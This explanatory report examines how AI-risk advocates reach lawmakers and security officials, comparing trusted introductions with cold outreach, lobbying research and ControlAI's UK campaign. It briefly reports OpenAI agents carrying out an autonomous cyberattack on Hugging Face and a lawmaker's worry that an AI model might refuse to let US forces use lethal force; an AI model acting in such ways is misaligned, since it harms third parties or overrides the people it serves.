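# Reaching senior policymakers and national-security officials about AI risk: introductions, direct contact and trusted intermediaries

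## How senior officials decide whom to hear

Some researchers, campaigners and employees of AI companies believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want lawmakers and the officials who run security policy to hear why. They disagree about how to reach them. Some use cold outreach, which means contacting an official or office with no prior connection and no one to vouch for them. They write to every office, ask for a meeting and state the risk outright. Others look for a warm introduction, a first contact made or endorsed by someone the official already knows. Either way, the office gets far more requests than it can grant, and someone other than the official usually sees the request first.

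One danger advocates raise is misuse, in which people turn AI to harmful ends such as designing a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, warns officials in its *Policymakers Guide to AI* (2025) of adversaries who automate hacking or develop malware that evades detection. Another danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Advocates usually connect it with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, or with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that roughly matches human abilities in all areas. The gravest claim is that such systems could kill everyone. Some heads of AI companies speak in similar terms. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic,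 had put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four.

### Who filters requests

Officials ration their attention on every subject. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Landry Signé of the Brookings Institution lists limited bandwidth, competing demands and urgent requests among the usual obstacles. These obstacles keep most problems off a government's agenda, regardless of merit. In practice, people in particular jobs do the rationing.

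In a US congressional office, the scheduler handles requests for the member's time. Schedulers seldom judge policy arguments themselves. They typically pass a request about AI to the aide who covers technology, and that aide takes the meeting, turns it down or recommends it to the member. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a conversation between Orpheus and hath, two pseudonymous users of the forum LessWrong, ranks the policy staff by influence. The chief of staff, who runs the office, comes first, followed by the legislative director, who oversees policy work, the legislative assistants, who each cover a set of issues, and the legislative correspondents, who mostly answer letters from constituents. Interns and fellows come last, though an intern can have more influence than this if the member trusts them as the office's expert on a subject.

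Orpheus held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, while working for the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Most were with legislative assistants and correspondents, and a few were with legislative directors. Staff later introduced Orpheus to two members of Congress. A "meeting with Congress" therefore tends to be with an aide, who Orpheus estimates has about a hundred other priorities. The member hears the argument only if the aide passes it on, in the aide's own words.

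British parliamentarians have fewer staff to do the filtering. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the offices that the campaign group ControlAI visited between late 2024 and May 2025. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituency work. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four, and some peers (members of the House of Lords) have none. In such small offices, an outsider's email is more likely to reach the parliamentarian directly, but the office rarely has time to study AI before the meeting or follow up afterwards.

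A UK minister's private office controls the minister's diary and decides which papers go into their evening reading. Career civil servants staff the office, and a principal private secretary leads it if the minister is in the cabinet. When a stranger asks for a meeting, the office commonly asks the department's policy officials whether the minister should accept, so the officials responsible for a policy get an early say on whether the minister hears from its critics. Special advisers can also help someone get a meeting. Ministers appoint them personally, they give political advice that career civil servants are not allowed to give, and a minister may agree to a short meeting on their recommendation.

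Few national-security officials decide anything alone, and much of their work is secret. In the United States, the staff of the National Security Council bring together the defence, diplomatic and intelligence agencies, and a question normally goes from a working-level committee to the agencies' deputy heads and then to cabinet members. An outsider who persuades one official still needs that official to make the case in meetings the outsider cannot attend. Officials also do much of their work in secure rooms, away from ordinary phones and email, and an outsider without a security clearance cannot see the intelligence they use to assess a warning. Officials can listen but often cannot say which parts of the argument classified information supports or contradicts, so an advocate may leave a meeting with no idea how it went.

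### Intermediaries, validators and gatekeepers

The phrase "having contacts" in government lumps several roles together. Suppose an AI researcher wants to reach a defence minister. A retired general who forwards the researcher's email to the minister is an intermediary, a person or body that carries a message, request or recommendation between an advocate and an official. If the general adds that the researcher is worth meeting, the email becomes a warm introduction. A retired general who signs a public letter about AI is a validator, someone whose support makes a claim credible to a certain audience, whether or not they ever arrange a meeting. A retired general who screens the post in the minister's office is a gatekeeper, someone who decides what reaches the official. Schedulers, chiefs of staff and private secretaries are all gatekeepers.

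Validators of this kind include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, lists both as signers of an October 2025 open letter that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Such names may influence officials even when nobody forwards anything to them. According to research summarised by Harvard Kennedy School, the messenger's perceived credibility and political affiliation may affect whether policymakers use a piece of evidence.

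One person can fill several roles, but each can fail in its own way. An intermediary with no standing on AI may get an email opened without changing how the minister reads it, and a validator's signature has little effect if the minister never sees the letter.

Access means getting an official's or senior aide's attention, usually in a meeting. Influence means a change in what an official believes, says or does that would not have happened without the contact. Access is easy to count. ControlAI, for example, reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff. Measuring influence requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action,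 according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). A campaigner who had briefed one of those members in August might claim some credit, perhaps rightly, but the member's statement alone could not show whether the briefing had made a difference.

### From a first conversation to action

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French think tank CeSIA, describes where officials stand on AI risk using a pipeline with four levels. At Level 0, officials know that serious people think there is a big problem. At Level 1, they are convinced that AI poses an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. At Level 2, they actively push for safety, and at Level 3, they do so even when they might lose something by it or have no allies.

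Many officials have not reached Level 0, and Segerie's typical meeting with a senior policymaker begins below it. A commenter on the post proposed a ladder with finer steps to cover these earlier stages. The table shows roughly how the two scales match.

| The commenter's ladder | What the official knows or does | Nearest level in Segerie's version |
|---|---|---|
| 0, clueless | Does not know of the idea that AI could cause an existential catastrophe | Below Level 0 |
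| 1, uninterested | Knows the idea, but not that serious people hold it | Below Level 0 |
| 2, interested | Knows that serious people see a big problem | Level 0 |
| 3, privately concerned | Agrees in private | Level 1 |
| 4, publicly concerned | Says so on the record | Level 1 |
| 5, active | Has taken at least one step to reduce the risk | Between Levels 1 and 2 |
| 6, committed | Pushes regularly, even at significant cost | Levels 2 and 3 |
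| 7, champion | Moves other politicians | Beyond Level 3 |

Segerie accepted the revision, which is better mainly because it separates officials' private beliefs from their public statements. Outsiders can observe only the statements, and an official may be convinced but say nothing, or may read out a statement of concern that an aide wrote.

Officials can act without first accepting the catastrophic argument, although both ladders assume that belief comes first. Segerie concedes that an advocate can sometimes win support for a recommendation that does not depend on understanding catastrophic risk. For example, Representative Don Beyer and a bipartisan group of House colleagues wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026 asking them to advance AI legislation, as Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports. They cited an autonomous cyberattack that OpenAI's agents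 had carried out on the company Hugging Face and the danger to critical infrastructure, so a member could sign the letter without any view on extinction. The ladders are more useful for describing how far an official accepts the catastrophic argument than for predicting votes.

Segerie also uses the ladder to explain why most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers are not worried about catastrophic AI risk. Segerie estimates that most of them have never had one serious conversation about it, and sees this as the main reason. The estimate comes from personal experience of meetings, and Segerie tells readers to discount it because Segerie's think tank holds such meetings for a living.

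### How much officials had heard by late 2026

The US Congress is the best documented case, because its members talk in public and several people have kept counts. Members were exposed to the subject early. Senate leaders held three all-senator briefings on AI and nine closed "AI Insight Forums" in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. By June 2025 the argument that AI could be catastrophic had reached at least one House hearing. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Representative Jill Tokuda asked there whether a state that lost control over its own systems could create an independent AI actor, and that Representative Dusty Johnson supposed the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

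Counts of members of Congress engaging with AGI or catastrophic risk rose steeply in 2026, though each count used a different measure. In January, Zephaniah Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) found roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously, including Republicans such as Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, whose stated worry was losing a race to China. By the middle of the year, a tracker by the AI Policy Network, a US advocacy group, listed 40 members publicly discussing AGI or loss of control. Segerie, citing the tracker, calculates that this is 7% of Congress, places those discussions at Level 0 or 1, and counts about three members at Level 3. In November, Amram's *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously.

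That last figure is about 30% of all members, four times the tracker's total. Some of the rise is surely real, since Coxon's warning came between the two counts. Some may come from the method, because "taking catastrophic risk seriously" is broader than discussing AGI or loss of control. Amram also had Anthropic's model Claude grade every member's statements, then checked nearly all the senators' grades but fewer of those in the House, so the Senate figure is safer to rely on.

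The subjects members raise when they are free to choose are just as informative. When a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics in April 2026, extinction was one of many concerns, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). One member asked about federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots, another asked about pornographic fakes, and a third feared that an AI model might refuse on moral grounds to let US forces use lethal force. Yassamin Ansari raised the war with Iran, energy use and the climate. Dave Min feared a revolution if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on people's districts. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

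The British evidence is older and thinner. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small tasks such as help with a speech, and that staff knew slightly more. This is one campaigner's impression of people who agreed to a briefing, about a third of them MPs, and it predates the events of 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that by September of that year more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill banning superintelligence.

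The best available proxy for what officials in international bodies hear is what outsiders send them. Segerie's team searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance and found the word "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Searching for exact words is a crude test, and a commenter who had Claude read the submissions for meaning found that 108, or 7%, mentioned loss of control or something like it.

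Segerie's claim that a conversation is missing therefore fits international forums better than it fits Washington at the end of 2026. Leaders in Washington and London had heard the warning and declined to act on it. The British government said a ban was not the right approach. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology, and President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, Common Dreams reports. A senior Democrat, the party's lead member on a House or Senate committee, told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker favoured a special committee on AI, partly because it "would be a waste" for the office's own staff to learn the subject in depth.

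## The case for going through people the official already trusts

Warm introductions can help officials who have no time to study AI decide which warnings about it deserve attention. On a technical subject, officials often cannot tell from an email whether a stranger is a careful researcher or a crank, since both may cite papers, say the matter is urgent and contradict famous scientists. Someone the official knows can help them judge, and has a reason to be honest, because that person would lose some of the official's trust by making a bad recommendation. The official therefore learns more from a request that such a person backs than from the same request sent cold.

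The argument for using a trusted intermediary holds only if that person has something to lose by passing on a bad message and knows enough about AI to judge it. A former minister who forwards every email risks little, because the official has probably stopped expecting much from those emails. An old friend who knows nothing about AI can vouch for a researcher's honesty, but not for the claim that a new model might escape human control.

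### What a recommendation is worth

Suppose an office receives 100 requests for meetings about AI, and 10 of them deserve one. A careful intermediary vouches for 60% of the deserving requests and 5% of the others, which comes to 6 deserving requests and 4.5 undeserving ones. About 57% of the requests this person backs therefore deserve a meeting, compared with 10% of all requests. A careless intermediary vouches for 80% of the deserving requests and 50% of the others, which comes to 8 and 45, so only about 15% of the requests this person backs deserve a meeting.

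| Intermediary | Requests backed | Deserving requests among them | Chance that a backed request deserves a meeting | Chance that one without backing does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (backs 60% of the deserving, 5% of the rest) | 10.5 | 6 | 57% | 4% |
| Careless (backs 80% of the deserving, 50% of the rest) | 53 | 8 | 15% | 4% |

The careless intermediary backs more of the deserving requests but is much less useful to the official, who would have to hold 53 meetings to find 8 good ones. With the careful intermediary, 10 or 11 meetings would yield 6. The careful intermediary is 12 times as likely to back a deserving request as an undeserving one, while the careless one is only 1.6 times as likely, and this ratio is what matters to the official. An advocate who talks a well-connected friend into introducing a dozen colleagues as a favour may therefore leave all twelve with introductions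 that are worth very little.

This also hurts people without backing. Their requests look worse than before, because the intermediary has already picked out many of the good ones. But the careful intermediary passes over 4 of the 10 deserving requests, and an office that read only backed requests would miss those four.

*Lobbyists as Gatekeepers*, by Hirsch, Kang and colleagues, formally models a similar process. (Its "gatekeepers" are intermediaries, since the politician still makes the decision.) An interest group wants a favour, and the politician does not know whether granting it would serve the politician's own interests. Finding out takes time, and without more information the politician would refuse. A lobbyist knows the answer and charges a fee to carry the request. If the politician trusts the lobbyist, the request is likelier to get a serious look, and sometimes the politician grants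 it without checking. But as that trust grows, the lobbyist's backing becomes worth more to clients with bad requests, and the lobbyist is more tempted to sell it to them. Lobbyists who share the politician's aims or have a personal tie to the politician resist this temptation better than those who care only about money, and can end up earning more.

To test the model, Hirsch and colleagues used 440 reports on lobbying for foreign governments between 2007 and 2010, which list individual contacts with members of Congress and their staff. Lobbyists mostly approached politicians whose views resembled their own. But among pairs of lobbyists and politicians with at least one contact, lobbyists brought fewer clients to the politicians they were closer to politically, although this pattern reversed among the most distant tenth of pairs. Lobbyists with government experience also brought fewer clients.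 Both results fit the idea that people with good access use it sparingly.

Lobbying fees also suggest that trusted contacts are valuable. Each extra contact with Congress was associated with a fee about 0.4% higher, and contact with a like-minded politician with a further 0.5%. This second premium was much larger when the client was an autocracy, possibly because politicians are more suspicious of autocracies and need more reassurance. If so, vouching should be especially valuable for arguments that officials find outlandish, as many find the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The comparison is loose because these lobbyists were paid. Unpaid intermediaries aren't tempted by a fee, but friendship or strong conviction can also make people careless.

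### Who makes a good intermediary

In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances are often more useful than close friends for reaching new people. A person's close friends tend to know each other and mostly know the same people, while acquaintances are more likely to belong to other circles. When Granovetter asked professionals who had found a job through a contact how often they saw that contact, most said occasionally or rarely. An AI researcher whose close friends are all AI researchers may still have an old university classmate who runs a senator's office.

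Ronald Burt, another sociologist, studied people who link groups that otherwise have little contact. He argued in *Structural Holes* (1992) that these brokers gain an advantage because they hear things early and can carry ideas from one group to the other. A former defence official who now works at an AI company is one example. They can explain to former colleagues in government what a safety test measures, and can tell people at the company what a minister has the power to do.

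However, the best intermediary, who is close to the official, may know the advocate only slightly and so have little basis for vouching for them. The advocate can address this by giving the intermediary time and material to check the work before asking for anything, though this takes longer than just asking for the official's email address.

*The Value of Biased Information* (1985), by the political scientist Randall Calvert, explains why an official might learn the most from an adviser who shares the official's bias. It considers a leader who leans towards one of two options and gets only a simple recommendation from an adviser. If the adviser leans the same way but recommends the other option, the leader has good reason to reconsider. An adviser who already favoured that option would probably have recommended it anyway, so the leader learns much less. For example, a minister who thinks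 AI companies exaggerate would learn little from a campaigner's recommendation to meet another campaigner, but more if the same recommendation came from an aide who usually dismisses AI news as hype.

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie says that after Anthropic's Mythos model drew officials' attention to cyberattacks, ministers' staff still asked whether it was all hype. Segerie would agree that Anthropic is good at marketing and that people had somewhat exaggerated the model's abilities, then insist that the underlying trend was real. Conceding this probably made the warning more credible. Even so, by Segerie's account, Mythos helped with cyber risk "but people stopped there".

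Intermediaries can also find the officials who already want to act. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) try to explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who agree with them, which makes little sense if lobbying is meant to change minds or buy votes. They argue that lobbying is mainly a form of help. Legislators have too few staff to draft bills, propose amendments and build coalitions on every issue they care about, so a lobbyist who supplies analysis, political intelligence and labour lets a sympathetic legislator do more on the issue they share.

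This help does not have to involve money. Hall and Deardorff point out that think tanks and public-interest groups with no campaign funds still get considerable access, and that offices sometimes seek them out. Under their theory, one of the most useful things an intermediary can know is which member already worries about AI but has nobody to work on it. The theory is less useful for dealing with unconvinced officials, because they think lobbyists have good reason to try to change legislators' preferences only in relatively uncommon conditions.

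### What connections earn

Lobbying firms in the United States have to report what their clients pay them, and researchers have used these records to estimate what connections are worth. The main difficulty is that well-connected lobbyists may also be more capable. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) addressed this by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the connection suddenly lost value while the lobbyists' skills and knowledge of Congress stayed the same, and their revenue fell by 24%.

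In a more detailed 2011 draft, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues tracked lobbyists in six-month periods from 1998 to 2008. They compared lobbyists whose former bosses left office with those whose former bosses, in the same party and chamber, stayed. Senate departures affected 88 lobbyists. Their revenue was not falling before the senator left, but it dropped in the next half-year and was still about 20% lower three years later. For the median lobbyist with this background, the loss came to about $182,000 a year. (This counts the full value of every contract the lobbyist worked on, so the lobbyist's own loss of pay was much smaller.) Revenue fell 36% if the senator sat on the Finance Committee and 31% if the senator sat on the Appropriations Committee, with no measurable effect if the senator sat on neither. Clients were apparently paying for a link to someone with power over their business.

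Connections seem to do more than help experts get a hearing. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) compared connections with expertise, using records of about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They treated lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to the politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. When politicians moved to new committees, connected lobbyists tended to follow them and take up the new issues, which would be surprising if they were selling knowledge of a subject. Clients paid 8 to 10% more when the team included a lobbyist with a relevant connection, and 3 to 5% more when it included a relevant specialist. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated what each lobbyist added to the price, only connections still earned a premium.

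The valuable connection is often to an aide. *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (McCrain 2018) finds that ties to former co-workers in Congress are the main reason former congressional staff are worth more as lobbyists. *Cashing In On Connections*, McCrain's summary of an earlier draft, defines these ties as people who once shared a congressional office with the lobbyist and still worked in Congress during the lobbyist's first year in the job. Going from 70 such ties to 128 predicted $155,000 more revenue in that year. Few people have 128 close friends from work, so most of these must be weak ties in Granovetter's sense. This is encouraging for advocates who know a few aides but no members of Congress.

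Connections can also form when a lobbyist moves into government. Egerod and McCrain found that lobbying firms earned 36% more, or roughly $320,000 a year, after one of their own lobbyists left for a government job. Links to congressional offices were worth more than links to executive agencies, so these results may apply a little less well to national-security officials, most of whom work in the executive branch.

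This evidence shows more about what clients will pay for than about what they get. Companies that spend money on connected lobbyists year after year presumably think they gain something, and a useless service would probably not keep its price for a decade. But Blanes i Vidal and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that clients benefit. A former aide might also earn more by explaining what a senator wants, without arranging any meeting. Some clients may also be paying for a firm's reputation. D’Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2024) found that a firm's revenue rose by 10 to 20% when former congressional officials joined it without registering as lobbyists, mainly because it gained new clients.

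*Exit Strategy* measures access more directly, though access, like revenue, does not show influence. It finds that members of Congress whose staff later become lobbyists also give lobbying firms more access. This is a correlation, and experiments that randomly vary who asks for a meeting are a better test.

Corporate clients also tend to ask officials for different things than AI campaigners do. A company that wants a lower tariff on one component is asking for a favour that few voters will notice, and the official can grant it without believing anything new. A campaigner who wants a ban on superintelligence is asking the official to accept a strange claim and then defend it in public. A trusted introduction could well get both a meeting but still help the company far more.

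### The insider strategy in AI policy

Segerie gives the fullest account of the insider strategy by someone who uses it on AI risk. Segerie argues that advocates cannot count on persuading a president or prime minister directly, because President Trump is out of reach and a president's views are roughly the average of their advisers' views anyway. Policy also depends on people below the top, such as the adviser who drafts a law, the minister who gives it priority and the office that enforces it. Segerie's targets are therefore the roughly 100 people who set the direction and the 1,000 around them, including staffers, cabinet advisers, think-tank researchers and leading journalists.

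Officials need to hear the message more than once, and from different sources. Segerie expects "almost nothing" from a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff who has twenty other priorities, and admits to often ignoring a problem until an independent source raises it too. Segerie thinks officials take an idea more seriously when several respected people push it separately. Funders of AI policy work tend to see a second group with the same message as redundant, which Segerie considers a mistake.

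The vouching example supports Segerie here, provided the sources are independent. If a second careful intermediary independently backs a request, the chance that it deserves a meeting rises from 57% to about 94%. If the second is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 57%. With two careless intermediaries who judge independently, it is only 22%.

It may be hard to find several people who can give an official independent opinions. Segerie estimates that the whole field of AI safety governance has around 500 people in 45 organisations, and guesses that perhaps five people in France meet policymakers and journalists about the subject. People in so small a field tend to know each other and read the same papers, so an official learns less from hearing three of them than from hearing three people who formed their opinions independently. The official would learn more if one of the three were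 a cybersecurity chief or an insurer who had reached a similar view alone.

Industry has a long head start in building relationships with officials. Segerie cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, showing that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, including ten for Google, while civil society had 12 and academics had one. The figures do not show how anyone got their meetings, but a newcomer who writes to the Commission is competing with people its officials already know.

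The strategy also depends on timing. Segerie's think tank, CeSIA, tried to use the attention that Mythos attracted but, in Segerie's judgement, moved too slowly. Segerie concludes that both the analysis and the relationships should be ready before the next crisis, because an official in a hurry will call people they already know. This is one of the better arguments for starting early, although it rests on one organisation's experience.

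Insiders can leave some of the work to others. Segerie believes that CeSIA gets invited to technical and diplomatic meetings partly because officials see it as a serious organisation, and that international institutions let pure advocacy groups go only so far. Other groups can apply pressure from outside, and a cautious organisation can invite someone blunter to speak. AI Safety Connect, which runs events alongside the international AI summits, has brought officials together with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%. According to an account Segerie quotes, some of the officials were shaken. Segerie would also like employees of AI companies to press their bosses to speak more candidly, because those bosses have better access to heads of state than any campaigner. Segerie concedes that insider work can compromise an advocate's integrity, but thinks people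 can do it well.

### Reaching people unlike oneself

A common objection is that introductions only lead to people who already resemble the advocate. Lobbying records give this some support. Bertrand and colleagues found no sign that lobbyists followed politicians of the other party to new committees. Of the lobbyists connected to a typical politician, 59% were non-specialists from the politician's own party, and fewer than 8% were specialists from the other party. An AI safety movement whose members mostly know people on one side of politics could use all its contacts and still reach few officials on the other side.

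Expertise seems to help people cross party lines. About 26% of the specialist lobbyists connected to a politician came from the other party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that politicians want better information and can learn more from people with opposing biases than from one side alone. Someone with technical knowledge of AI may therefore get a hearing from officials who would otherwise have little to do with them.

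The objection also confuses the intermediary's resemblance to the official with their resemblance to the advocate. Calvert's argument requires only the first. A left-wing researcher who wants to reach a conservative senator needs one acquaintance whom the senator's staff respect, and is better off with a sceptical conservative than with an enthusiastic ally.

The same reasoning applies across borders. Segerie reports a remark by the US policy writer Dean Ball that officials in many countries hear "AGI" as an American imperialist idea and think it slightly discrediting to mention. Segerie proposes sending advocates who have no ties to American AI companies. That seems right if officials distrust the messenger, but it would do less for those who have understood the argument and think it is wrong.

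Introductions can't help advocates who have no contacts who know an official, or reach officials who don't know anyone who takes AI risk seriously. Intermediaries also have reputations to protect, so they may pass on a request about cyberattacks but quietly drop one about extinction. In the example, the careful intermediary passed over four of the ten deserving requests. If those were the four most alarming, the official would have six excellent meetings and still underestimate the risk from AI.

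## The case for contacting officials directly

An advocate who writes to an official directly needs nobody's permission and can reach offices that introductions don't. An email takes minutes to write, and the sender can reuse most of the text for hundreds of offices, so little effort is lost if one ignores it.

Advocates are also bad at guessing who will listen. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, began by looking for those with a known interest in AI, which was slow and reached few people. When the team wrote to parliamentarians more widely, more agreed to a briefing than García Martínez had expected. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* later reported that party made little difference to how a meeting went. It mattered more whether the parliamentarian had, for example, studied computer science or had a child who worked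 in tech. Orpheus also found no region or political leaning that predicted which congressional staff would be sympathetic, though the sample was small. An advocate can look up a politician's party and committees but not their children's jobs, so writing to everyone is a sensible way to find the sympathetic ones.

Many offices also lack basic facts that a stranger can supply. García Martínez quotes Mass_Driver, a pseudonymous advocate in Washington, who in December 2024 met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a member's district office asked Mass_Driver for material explaining what a data centre is. In Britain, several MPs told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks.

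A trusted introduction is most useful when officials can't judge a message for themselves. They can judge a basic briefing fairly well, because they know whether they learned something and whether the visitor answered their questions. For claims they can't judge, an advocate can show them a list of credible people who share the concern. García Martínez, for example, gives parliamentarians the list of scientists and company heads who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, and watches them read the names.

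### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez held the first meetings in September 2024, and the team began briefing parliamentarians systematically that November. By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. About 42% were with MPs, 35% with peers and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed the campaign's statement, according to lgonza, who co-wrote a comparison of ControlAI with other British campaigns.

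The campaign has five steps: cold outreach, a briefing, a request to sign the statement, a public comment by the parliamentarian, and action in Parliament. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour compare this to how companies manage sales. Each step has a metric that even a new graduate can work on raising. They contrast this with the "artisanal" work they think has dominated the field, which depends on exceptional people doing things that are hard to repeat, such as writing a successful book.

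After the first email, most of the work is following up. García Martínez advises against treating one or two unanswered messages as a refusal, because parliamentarians get so much mail that a reply often depends on the message being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. García Martínez reports that nobody has been angry about the reminders and some people have thanked the team for them. This is weak evidence that the reminders do no harm, since García Martínez also says parliamentarians are too polite to complain that a meeting wasted their time.

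A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attend. García Martínez prepares by searching the parliamentary record for what the politician has said about AI. The briefing ends with a request to support a short statement, which repeats the experts' warning about extinction, describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. A specific request also helps the politician. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier.

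At the end of each meeting, García Martínez tries to ask whether a colleague might be interested. The team contacts that colleague directly, and asks for an introduction if they are hard to reach.

### When supporters began to recruit colleagues

The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. Staff and MPs who saw an early version of the statement said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and the first people to sign had no colleagues' names to point to if anyone mocked them. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50 as the team gave more briefings. After that, García Martínez says, supporters began introducing colleagues to the team, meetings became easier to get and interest spread among parliamentarians.

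ControlAI's cold outreach had therefore begun to produce warm introductions. A parliamentarian who has signed is a good intermediary because they know their colleagues well and have already put their name to the claim. The cold emails improved too, since ControlAI could now tell a sceptical MP that dozens of other politicians had signed.

The published counts allow a rough check on this account. By May 2025, García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians and about a third had signed, which suggests around 23 supporters. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* dates the hundredth supporter to the week of 11 December 2025.

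| Period | Supporters at the end | New supporters a month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to mid-May 2025 | About 23 (estimate) | 4 |
| Mid-May to mid-December 2025 | Just over 100 | 11 |
| Mid-December 2025 to early May 2026 | 125 | 5 |

Recruitment more than doubled in the second half of 2025, which fits García Martínez's description. It then fell by about half, and in August 2026 ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still put the total at "over 125". The most willing parliamentarians had probably signed by then. ControlAI had also turned to a harder request, a ban on superintelligence, and drafted the bill that MPs and peers took up in September, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

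Introductions may not explain all of the faster growth in 2025. More constituents were using ControlAI's online tool to email their representatives in those months, although lgonza estimates these emails alone produced only 5 to 10 signatures. García Martínez also credits the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. ControlAI has not published how many meetings came from introductions and how many from cold emails.

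As supporters recruit others, the campaign loses some control of its message. Miotti and colleagues say they talk only about extinction risk, because vaguer worries about AI lead to weak policy. But *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the peer Luciana Berger as leading ControlAI's campaign, and her definition of success includes "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. Supporters who also care about such investment can reach colleagues whom ControlAI would not, but those colleagues may come away with a different idea of the campaign's purpose.

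### How many approaches lead to a signature

ControlAI does not publish how many parliamentarians it emailed or how many replied, so outsiders cannot calculate its response rate. They can estimate its meeting rate, the share of contacts that led to a meeting, if they assume that the team approached every parliamentarian. The group's head, posting as Andrea (2026), supports that assumption by describing the campaign as starting with "cold outreach to all lawmakers".

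Britain has 650 MPs and roughly 800 peers, and its devolved legislatures had 279 members until the Welsh parliament grew in May 2026. That makes about 1,730 people. ControlAI says it has briefed over 150 parliamentarians, so if it contacted everyone, the meeting rate would be about 9%. On the same assumption, García Martínez's 140 first briefings give rates of about 9% for MPs, 6% for peers and 11% for the devolved legislatures. If the team approached only 1,000 people, the overall rate would be 15%.

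Both figures include meetings that came through introductions or after many reminders spread over more than a year, so they don't show what a single cold email achieves. A group that sent one round of emails and stopped should expect much less.

The conversion rate, the share of briefed parliamentarians who signed, rose from one in three in García Martínez's 2025 account to about 48.5% in lgonza's. Part of the rise may come from a change in definition. The later figure excludes politicians who already supported the campaign before their meeting and those who signed without a meeting. The earlier figure was the share of signers among all the lawmakers García Martínez had met. If those lawmakers included existing supporters who had nothing left to sign, excluding them would raise the rate.

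Someone briefed in April 2025 could also have signed in October and counted only in the later figure. And briefings probably became more persuasive as the team practised and the list of supporters grew. If 23 of the first 70 parliamentarians signed, and 48.5% of 150 (about 73) had signed a year later, then about 50 of the next 80 must have signed, or 62%, unless some of the first group signed later. Without a breakdown by date, nobody can tell how much each explanation contributed.

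By the same calculation, many signatures did not come from briefings. If about 73 people signed because of a meeting, some 50 of the 125 signed without one or before it began. Using lgonza's count of just over 160 meetings lowers that to about 47, still more than a third of the 125. Constituents' emails account for only a few of these signatures. Some of the other signatories presumably signed after hearing from a colleague or reading an email containing the statement, which would fit García Martínez's account of support spreading inside Parliament.

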